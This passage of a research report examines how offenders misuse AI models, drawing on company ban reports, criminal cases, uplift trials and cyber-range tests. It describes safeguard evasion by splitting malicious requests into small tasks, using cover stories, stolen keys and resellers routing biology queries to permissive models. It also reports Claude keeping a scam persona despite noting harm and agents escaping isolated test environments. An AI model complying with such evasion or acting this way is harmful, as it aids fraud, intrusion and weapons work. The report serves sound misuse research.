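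Ordinary safeguards can hinder someone trying to collect restricted material from a model. Zhipu tried to harvest answers to hacking exercises from Fable, which has stronger cybersecurity safeguards than Anthropic's other public models. Anthropic says that these safeguards made the attempt much less effective and that Zhipu gave up on Fable. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

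## Documented offenders: company misuse reports and criminal cases

Unlike a leaked customer list, AI companies' reports on banned accounts often describe an offender's requests, methods and victims, because the companies can read what their users ask. OpenAI began publishing these reports in February 2024 and had covered more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic and Google publish similar reports. Police and court files add a few offenders whom no AI company could have caught.

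The companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September 2026 report covers the most notable and novel cases it found, not typical misuse. The published cases therefore give an idea of what kinds of people misuse AI and what help they get, but not of how common each kind is.

### Fraud groups

Fraud groups mostly use AI for routine tasks. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation, translation and conversations with victims. OpenAI found that an apparently Cambodian network was using AI to speed up its existing work and reduce mistakes. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also banned people posing as a dating agency, law firms and US officials.

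In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a network in Poipet, on Cambodia's border with Thailand, after a tip from WhatsApp. IT之家's *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026) says the group used ChatGPT to invent identities, translate messages to victims and draft internal notices. Its members won people's trust, then steered them into fake cryptocurrency or gold investments. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* adds that they ran scams involving fake police. OpenAI doesn't know the total losses, but some of the scammers mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars.

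The Poipet accounts also produced material that pointed to human trafficking and forced crime. Some of the people typing the requests may therefore have been victims who had no say in which AI tools they used.

Evidence also comes from outside AI companies. CNA's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) describes an investigation that found scammers in Southeast Asia and elsewhere relying on American technology.

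The Chinese dating-app studio that bought resold access to Claude worked on a larger scale. Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026. The studio also hired real people for tasks the personas couldn't do, such as live video calls. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning mentioned the harm, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but its replies stayed in character.

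Anthropic (2025) described a Telegram bot that wrote messages for romance scammers and advertised Claude as one of its models. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, far more than the number of paying customers counted for any malicious AI service, but it is unclear how many of these users paid or were scammers. Models will usually write flattering messages to a stranger without a jailbreak, so the bot was mainly selling convenience.

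### A ransomware seller who depended on Claude

Anthropic's August 2025 report describes the clearest published case of AI helping a low-skill offender. A person based in Britain used Claude to develop several versions of ransomware and sold them on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that the person could not have written or repaired the essential parts, such as the encryption, without Claude. It banned the account and alerted other companies.

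Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of novices building working tools with malicious AI services. This case doesn't contradict that finding, because the seller used a mainstream model, but it shows that at least one person without the usual skills could make ransomware good enough to advertise. The number of buyers is unknown, as is whether the ransomware worked against a real victim.

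### Skilled criminals

The same report from Anthropic describes someone who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) says that Claude helped to find targets, collect passwords and break into networks. Claude also analysed the victims' finances to set the ransoms. Anthropic called the offender sophisticated, so Claude helped an already capable criminal do the work of several people.

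Positive Technologies' *ИИ в 2026* describes a similar attack on Mexican government agencies in late 2025 and early 2026. The attackers used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to gather information, look for weaknesses and write code to exploit them. They stole hundreds of millions of records. They got the models to cooperate by telling them a cover story, which cost nothing. The agencies could have prevented the attack with ordinary precautions such as installing updates promptly and using strong passwords.

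In 2026, several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters used Claude to speed up the kind of thefts the group was already known for. One broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another ran a shop for stolen payment cards and carelessly exposed the addresses and passwords of their own systems.

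A Russian-speaking criminal who wanted a better model than the public could get attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt to reach the model failed, but the attacker stole working AI keys from one company. The same person had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial companies, and had sought up to $2.5 million for one set of stolen data.

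Refusals probably hinder skilled criminals less when a task also has legitimate uses. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups that were refining password stealers and a remote access trojan. IT Brew (2025) reports that OpenAI's models refused clearly malicious requests with no legitimate use. A programmer can still ask for many of the ordinary parts of such malware separately.

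Google reported that it had, for the first time, seen an attacker with a zero-day exploit (code that uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented that.

### How much skill the hacktivist had

Anthropic argues in its September 2026 report that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. One of its main examples is a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) who targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of them, and also used stolen data, including health identifiers, to build a search engine that let anyone search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

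It is alarming that one person did all this, but Anthropic gives little evidence of what the hacktivist could do without AI. The hacktivist had a custom scanner for finding exposed AI keys and a system for rotating the stolen ones, and used a previously undocumented flaw to get into websites, but Claude helped with much of the programming. The person may have been a novice, or a competent programmer who would have managed a smaller campaign without AI.

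Positive Technologies reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *ИИ в 2026*. It says state-level groups and trained attackers gain most, because they understand the operation and can work around AI's mistakes, and AI won't enable a beginner to carry out complex attacks straight away. Most of the serious attacks in the published cases fit this view, though the ransomware seller is an exception. The two companies may also mean different things by "skill", since someone who can organise a campaign may still depend on AI for most of the code.

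### State groups

In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a suspected Chinese state group. The operators gave Claude Code access to standard hacking tools and let it carry out most of the work, from finding targets to sorting stolen data. They attacked about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, gave the group the maximum score on Anthropic's scale of AI-assisted risk. The score largely reflects how the group linked the stages of its attacks rather than the number of techniques it tried, since dozens of medium-risk users tried about as many.

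The most advanced state case of 2026 is a Russian-speaking operation that Anthropic connects with Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russian foreign intelligence. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents changed the malware until it evaded detection again. Anthropic says this could in theory let attackers adapt faster than defenders can respond.

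Some state-linked users are still students. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group, probably based in Changsha, were undergraduates, and one of them was interviewing for a hacking job at a security company. The group targeted about 50 organisations, and its research programme found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. Its members had relevant training, so they were hardly low-skill offenders, but before AI few people would have expected undergraduates to achieve this much.

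An Iranian operator used free Claude accounts to develop surveillance malware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the operator broke the work into smaller tasks. A patient user with free accounts therefore had little reason to pay for a criminal chatbot.

Google's reports also describe growing use of AI by capable groups. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malware that used AI to change its behaviour during live attacks. In February 2026, Google reported that AI had made attackers more productive in target research, social engineering and malware development.

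Propaganda seems to have benefited less. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns that attracted almost no genuine interest. ChatGPT wrote comments and made cartoons for them, but refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. A Russian campaign built around a fake Israeli think tank also reached relatively small audiences, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes another Russian case, in which a front organisation in Latin America published mostly original research by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for.

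### Weapons developers and individuals planning violence

Anthropic's 2026 report also covers groups developing conventional weapons. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of human programmers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The members already had hardware and relevant expertise. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of their requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, but the test apparently failed, and they returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that worked offline.

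People who plan violence are a different group, and there is little public evidence about their use of AI. On 1 January 2025, a serving American soldier set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. OpenAI said the model had given him information already available on the internet, with warnings against illegal activity. He had served in the special forces, so he probably already knew a good deal about weapons.

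In May 2025, a man died while bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They did not publicly name the program or say whether it had refused any of his questions.

Neither public account mentions a paid jailbreak, and in the Las Vegas case the man apparently got answers without one. But police learn what someone asked a chatbot mainly by searching a suspect's devices after an attack or arrest. Someone who gave up after a chatbot refused to answer would probably never appear in a police file, so the number of such people can't be estimated from these two cases.

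### Makers of abusive sexual images

The Storm-2139 case involved people who made sexual images of celebrities on Microsoft's servers. Others use image software on their own computers, where no company can monitor what they make. In May 2024, American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin software engineer with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make thousands of sexual images of children. Investigators found him after Instagram reported that he had sent such images to a minor.

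In October 2024, a British court sentenced a man from Bolton to 18 years in prison for offences that included turning photographs of real children into abuse images. He used commercial 3D software with an AI function. He took paid commissions, and the police caught him after he offered one to an undercover officer. His customers paid for finished images, so they did not need AI tools themselves.

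Police noticed both men when they shared or sold images. Someone who makes images and keeps them private is much harder to find, so police cases probably underrepresent people who use local models privately.

### What the offenders bought or stole

The table compares the main cases. "None reported" means the published accounts mention no purchase or theft of access, though either may have occurred.

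| Type | Case | Skill without AI | Model | Bought or stolen | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud group | Poipet scammers, 2026 | Experienced at fraud, technical skill unclear | ChatGPT | None reported | Banned, total losses unknown | IT之家 |
| Fraud group | Dating-app studio, 2026 | App developers | Claude and others | Resold access | Banned after contact with 25,000 people | Anthropic |
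| Low-skill offender | Ransomware seller, 2025 | Could not build the product | Claude | None reported | Banned, sales unknown | Anthropic |
| Skilled criminal | Data extortionist, 2025 | Sophisticated, according to Anthropic | Claude Code | None reported | Banned after at least 17 thefts | Anthropic |
| Skilled criminals | Attack on Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | Unclear | Claude Code, GPT-4.1 | None reported | Hundreds of millions of records stolen | Positive Technologies |
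| Skilled criminals | ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Experienced | Claude | Stolen keys | Banned after many thefts | Anthropic |
| Political hacker | French-speaking hacktivist, 2026 | Unclear | Claude | Stolen keys | Got into at least 14 organisations | Anthropic |
| State group | Suspected Chinese spies, 2025 | High | Claude Code | None reported | A few successful intrusions | Guru and colleagues |
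| State group | Suspected Russian spies, 2026 | High | Claude | None reported | Hundreds of gigabytes of data stolen | Anthropic |
| Image makers | Storm-2139 users, 2024 | Unclear | DALL-E | Stolen access with jailbreaking features | Microsoft sued | Microsoft |
| Image maker | Bolton man, 2024 | Able to use 3D software | Commercial 3D software | None reported | 18 years in prison | British court |
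| Violent individual | Las Vegas soldier, 2025 | Military training | ChatGPT | None reported | Died in the attack | Police |
| Violent individual | Palm Springs bomber, 2025 | Unclear | Not named | None reported | Died in the attack | Federal investigators |

None of these offenders is known to have bought a jailbreak prompt or a subscription to a criminal chatbot. Several used stolen or resold access. The rest seem to have used ordinary accounts, and those who needed to get past a refusal apparently did so themselves.

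These records are some evidence that successful offenders rarely depend on the jailbreak market, but they would miss many customers even if the market were large. A model maker can't tell whether someone wrote a jailbreak or bought it. If a criminal uses a wrapper, the model maker sees the seller's account, and the customer may never appear separately. Customers of a service built on an open-weight model don't appear at all.

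*ИИ в 2026* identifies the leaked service with about 200 subscribers among more than 4,000 accounts as WormGPT, and dates the leak to February 2026. The alleged wormgpt.ai database appeared that month, so the two may be the same leak. If they are, the poster's figure of more than 19,000 users was exaggerated or counted something other than accounts. Positive Technologies expects criminal chatbots to be replaced by services that sell ways to bypass mainstream models' restrictions.

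### Chemical and biological weapons

There is very little evidence that people seeking chemical or biological weapons buy jailbreaks or jailbroken models. None of the available forum studies, test purchases or leaked customer records identifies such a buyer. Anthropic's five biology cases are the closest evidence, but the company does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

Some of these scientists were indirect customers of the resale trade. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The research was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries Anthropic does not serve access to American models. The platform's developers knew refusals annoyed their customers, so they began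 sending sensitive biology questions to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

This shows that some users wanted a way around biology safeguards enough that a supplier built one. But the customers were working scientists who wanted help with papers and grants, and many may have had no interest in weapons.

A second case suggests that the classifiers limited the help a determined scientist could get. The scientist, who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the scientist used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged the help they gave to be mostly clerical.

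So few people want chemical or biological weapons that finding none on open forums is weak evidence that none are there. The forum threads that Dupont and colleagues studied had 1,661 contributors. Even if these people were a random sample of forum members and none of them wanted such a weapon, the statistical "rule of three" means the true share could still be as high as 3 in 1,661, or about one in 550. Among 100,000 members, that would be about 180 people, and a single capable one could do enormous harm.

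The uncertainty is greater still because the researchers were looking for discussion of AI and cybercrime. Someone planning a biological attack has no particular reason to visit a hacking forum and strong reason not to announce the plan there. The absence of known buyers therefore can't show that the risk is negligible, but it doesn't suggest that there are hidden buyers either. Any estimate of their number would have to come from other evidence.

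### Larger sets of cases

Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared the users' activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. About 69 percent of the users sought help developing tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5 percent used AI to spread from one machine to others inside a victim's network (lateral movement).

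The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. The share of users with at least a medium score rose from about 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score measures how concerning a case is, not whether an attack would succeed.

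Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28) and would account for about 8 percent of its variation. Guru and colleagues conclude that the people who get the most from AI are not necessarily the most skilled.

That conclusion is reasonable for these accounts, but it doesn't show that skill matters little in general. Anthropic chose the 832 accounts because it had enough detail about what their users did, which probably excludes both people who asked one crude question and experts who hid their purpose well. Removing people from both ends of the skill range tends to weaken a correlation with skill.

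*AI and Cybersecurity 2027*, a study by Positive Technologies and AI Talent Hub, collected 55 documented cases of AI use in cyberattacks. Attackers used AI to research targets, write malicious code, process stolen data and extort victims. In five cases, a model acted autonomously or nearly so. Коммерсантъ reports that these five include legal searches for software flaws and tests in which AI agents escaped from an isolated environment and broke into real systems. Fewer than five of the autonomous or nearly autonomous cases were therefore criminal or state attacks.

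The 55 cases are useful because they involve users of more than one company. But they include only cases that someone chose to publish, and autonomous attacks are more newsworthy than translated scam messages, so the true share of autonomous cases is probably well below five in 55.

### Offenders the companies cannot see

Each AI company sees only its own users, and it sees some of them only partly. The platform for life scientists reached Claude through a service that kept no record of its customers' requests. OpenAI found the Poipet network after a tip from WhatsApp, and Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in Africa after a tip from a group that investigates the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner. Both operations might have gone unnoticed for longer without those tips.

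Companies also have reasons to publish some cases and not others. A dramatic case that ends in a ban makes the company look vigilant, and reports on foreign rivals or spies can help it argue for government action. Companies have less reason to publish a case in which safeguards failed badly and nobody noticed for months, although Anthropic does describe several failures. Anthropic also reports no malicious cyber activity on its more heavily protected Fable and Mythos models. That could mean the safeguards worked, offenders avoided those models, or Anthropic missed some offenders.

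People who use only local models are missing from these records. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on local machines. Positive Technologies and AI Talent Hub estimate that such models catch up with closed ones on hacking tasks in 5 to 13 months, so an offender who switches to one may give up less than a year of progress.

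Anthropic learned of one such system only because its developer used Claude to build it. The developer, probably a consultant in Mali, designed a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished platform runs on local models, so banning the developer from Claude did not stop the surveillance.

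## Experiments on how much AI help raises an attacker's ability

Case files show what offenders did with AI, but rarely what the same people could have done without it. Experiments can measure that difference, called uplift. Researchers recruit people of known skill, randomly split them into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use AI, and the other has only ordinary resources such as search engines and videos. If 30 percent of the AI group and 20 percent of the other group succeed, AI has raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, or by half.

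A model's benchmark score measures how many questions the model answers correctly by itself, not how much it raises an attacker's ability. People using the model may do worse than it does if they ask the wrong question, distrust a correct answer or can't carry out the instructions. They may also do better, because they can notice mistakes and try again. The score doesn't show how well they would have done with a search engine instead.

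It also matters whether the model's safeguards are on. A trial without safeguards comes close to measuring what someone would gain from a jailbreak that always worked, while a trial with them measures how much help people get from an ordinary account. Randomly assigning people to a safeguarded or an unsafeguarded version of the same model would measure the value of a jailbreak directly, but none of the trials below did this.

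### Biology novices in the laboratory and at a computer

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and received safety training, but no protocols. Everyone could search the internet, and 77 of them could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers.

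Only four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) finished the three central tasks. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

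The trial therefore can't rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success on a typical task. But about 95 percent of the people with AI still failed to complete the central sequence, so models of that generation didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. Participants with AI thought it less helpful by the end than in the second week, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

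Novices gained much more on tasks they could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems. AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change if read as a ratio of success rates.

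Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so this doesn't show how the two groups would compare if both had AI, or which would gain more from it. The models alone often beat the novices using them, which suggests that many novices didn't know how to get the best out of the models or when to trust them.

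Almost 90 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards barely reduce dangerous use, but this is too strong because the participants were answering test questions, many of which may not have looked dangerous to the models. Only 11 percent of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had placed in a stricter safety category than its earlier models.

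Anthropic made that decision partly because of its own trials, in which people with Claude did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier uplift studies had extremely small samples of around 8 to 10 people. They also measured plans, and the laboratory trial suggests that much of an advantage in planning can disappear when a novice has to do the laboratory work.

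### Trials of hacking and phishing

Hacking happens on a computer, so a model can do more of the work itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned a trial from the research organisation RAND to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* that 157 people, half of them using AI, attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Some were novices and others had technical backgrounds.

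AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed the attacks, and almost nobody completed the harder ones with or without it. On the easiest, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Novices who finished an attack were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Novices may have gained more, though these differences could be due to chance. Most of the novices' gain came at the beginning of an attack, where AI may have taught them the basics or encouraged them to continue.

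Unlike the laboratory trial, this one included models that refused some requests. Half of the people with AI met a refusal, and 40 percent of that group needed three or more follow-ups. So dealing with the safeguards took noticeable effort for about one in five AI users.

By April 2026, AI agents could do the same challenges almost by themselves. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave them to Claude Code, which solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants were given eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a process froze. In one case, a model saved time by building on another model's progress against the same target.

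This second study tested the agent rather than a group of novices. It still comes close to measuring uplift, because almost nobody in the first trial could finish the harder challenges, with or without a chatbot. Anyone able to install Claude Code and give it similar instructions would probably have succeeded. Sperisen and colleagues reasonably infer that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. However, the targets in the study had no defenders, and the challenges specified what the agent had to achieve.

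*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent trial with a less structured task. Forty people had eight hours to find as many weaknesses as possible in a simulated network. They were matched in pairs, mainly by experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. One person in each pair could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model.

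The person with AI found more weaknesses and scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. People with AI found an average of 15.3 weaknesses, compared with 5.6 for people without it. AI also helped people get beyond the outer part of the network. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI found a weakness on an internal machine, compared with three of the 20 without.

The researchers also ran the agent once on its own. It found 22 weaknesses and scored 76, above the average of 66 for people using AI, but it never got into the internal network. People therefore seem to have contributed something important, although a single run with one model is weak evidence about what agents can do unaided.

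AI seems to have helped middling participants catch up with the best, though Yu and colleagues don't establish whether beginners or experts gained more. The median score was 13 without AI and 56.5 with it, while the top score was 158 without AI and 135 with it. The person who scored 158 might have done even better with AI.

Phishing is harder to measure because success depends on the victim. In the test by Lin and colleagues, AI-written emails fooled slightly fewer people than older ones, but the test didn't measure how much AI helps a particular scammer. A scammer who writes poor English could gain a lot from AI even if the email is no more convincing than one by a fluent scammer. And someone who can send ten times as many messages may find more victims even if each message works slightly less well.

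### Underground services against other models

Someone considering a malicious AI service needs to know whether it outperforms the alternatives. Between February and April 2025, the security company Forescout tested more than 50 models on the same four tasks. Two tasks required finding a flaw in a short piece of code, and the other two required helping a researcher write a working exploit.

None of the 16 open-weight models fully solved any task. The researchers collected 23 underground services but could test only 11 properly. Seven others appeared abandoned, including some that had sold "lifetime access" for up to $300, and five required a subscription, which the researchers declined to buy for ethical reasons. Of the 11, nine found the first flaw, seven found the second, six produced the simpler exploit, and none produced the harder one. The 17 mainstream models did best overall, but only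 three produced a working exploit in the most difficult tests.

The underground services probably beat the open-weight models because several of them ran on mainstream models, including versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Grok. The open-weight models were also compressed, and many were small. But the sellers had made the mainstream models worse to use. Telegram's limit on message length made it hard to receive long pieces of code, and some bots treated every message as a new conversation. Two supposedly unrestricted services refused requests during the exploit tasks. A buyer who could already get a mainstream model to cooperate would have gained nothing from these products.

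Forescout repeated the tasks in 2026 with eight newer models, this time running them as agents. It also asked each model five times to find a serious flaw in an old version of OpenNDS, real software that runs on routers and Wi-Fi access points.

| Model | Type | Found both test flaws | Simpler exploit | Harder exploit | Runs that found a serious flaw in OpenNDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mainstream | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 5 |
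| Gemini 3 Pro | Mainstream | Yes | Yes | No | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Mainstream | Yes | Refused | Refused | 0 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 of 5 |
| GLM-5 | Open-weight | Yes | Yes | No | 0 of 5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Open-weight | Yes | No | Not attempted | 1 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5 | Open-weight | Yes | No | Not attempted | 0 of 5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Open-weight | Yes | No | Not attempted | 0 of 5 |

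The open-weight models had improved greatly in a year. Kimi matched Claude on all four original tasks, but these are public exercises that a model may have seen in training. On the real software, Kimi reported only flaws that didn't exist or couldn't be exploited. An expert would eventually notice this, but a novice could waste days trying to exploit these flaws.

The researchers tested no new underground services because they found no convincing candidates, and advertisements for such services had nearly disappeared from the forums they watched. They considered Xanthorox, which earlier tests had found to use Google's Gemini. Its seller wanted $8,000 a year for a coding subscription, or $2,800 for a one-month trial, and claimed to have four customers on that plan. The seller conceded that it was unrealistic to expect better results than the leading AI companies achieve.

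### How far open-weight models lag behind

A blocked user who switches to an open-weight model loses some ability, and several researchers have tried to measure this loss by how many months open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the longer attacks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have shrunk.

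AISI's newer figure of 4 to 7 months overlaps with the 5 to 13 months that Коммерсантъ reported from Positive Technologies and AI Talent Hub. The estimates may differ because of the tasks and models chosen.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Refusals hardly affected the tests of the open-weight models.

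These estimates are for the best open-weight models, but most buyers of malicious AI services seem to get weaker ones. Customers of the original WormGPT, or of the repackaged Mistral model in the leak, were probably much more than 13 months behind.

### The December 2026 test of a hardened network

The best closed models have meanwhile become far more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, which represents a company doing sensitive research. In April, a model had become the first to complete an attack on AISI's small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy is better protected, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

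OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, presumably refers to an unusually fast run.

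Each model started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to take control of the research department's Windows systems. It had to work out how to do this for itself, and did original security research along the way. But several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI responding to alarms.
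- An important Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks. A real company's network could be harder to attack, but it could also be easier, because old software and careless employees often give attackers a way in.

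The security company Irregular found similarly mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model succeeded in every simple network attack and every test of finding and exploiting flaws. But it didn't break into any fully hardened target, and it succeeded in only 52 percent of the tests of avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. The lack of active defenders may therefore have affected the results of AISI's test considerably.

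AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But for a novice who could not break into Zero Energy alone, a model that always succeeds without help would supply nearly all the ability needed.

At $168, a successful run costs less than some subscriptions to fake hacking AIs. But a customer can't simply buy GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, even through a stolen account, and no service that researchers have examined offered anything comparable. If open-weight models stay 4 to 13 months behind closed ones, one with similar abilities would arrive between spring 2027 and early 2028. AISI warns against assuming that the gap will stay the same, because its measurements don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models have made since April 2026.

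### Whether skill still matters when agents work alone

Forum users reported that AI-written code worked only when someone with expertise guided the model. Talos, Cisco's security research arm, similarly found that novices using AI could create malicious tools but had limited success, while advanced users built much more sophisticated ones.

A large hacking contest had a similar result. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams became considerably more productive with agents, while less skilled teams did less well. Teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so those that did may have differed from the others in other ways. The organiser, Hack The Box, sells security training, so it has an interest in showing that human skill still matters.

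These findings seem to conflict with the RAND trial, in which novices apparently gained more. Task difficulty could explain the difference. Skilled people would succeed at an easy task anyway, so AI can help novices more. On a hard task, a novice may fail even with AI, while an expert can correct the AI's mistakes and finish. The people who gain most are those who would find the task slightly too difficult without AI.

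Agents change this because they can correct many of their own mistakes. Between the two RAND studies, challenges that neither novices nor technical users could solve became easy for anyone who could install the right software. For tasks like these, the claim that AI mainly helps skilled users is out of date, since it was based largely on chatbots, which leave the user to run the code and work out what went wrong.

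An attacker's skill still matters for the parts of a crime that agents do badly or that the tests leave out. CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets* describes an earlier experiment in which agents attacked cheaply and quickly when a person gave them a clear target, but did much worse when they had to choose targets and priorities themselves. In the survey by Yu and colleagues, 60 people said they usually gave an agent a goal and let it plan and carry out the work, but 46 of them said they still had to intervene.

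AISI's result suggests that the strongest models need much less of this help once given a goal, but its test also supplied the target. A real criminal has to choose a victim worth attacking, avoid being caught and turn stolen data into money. A fraudster who is good at those things but can't program may gain more from an agent without safeguards than a beginner or an expert hacker would.

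## Estimating the number, skill and spending of attackers

Nobody has published a count of the people who pay for jailbreaks or criminal chatbots, so any estimate has to combine a few scattered figures with reasoning about when buying makes sense. Economists and security researchers worked out much of that reasoning years ago for older criminal markets.

### Why buyers distrust cheap offers

*Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) asks why thieves sold stolen credit card numbers for between 50 cents and $12 when each card supposedly gave access to thousands of dollars. The thieves advertised on Internet Relay Chat, a system of open chat channels. Many sellers were "rippers", who took the money and delivered nothing, or sold numbers that didn't work.

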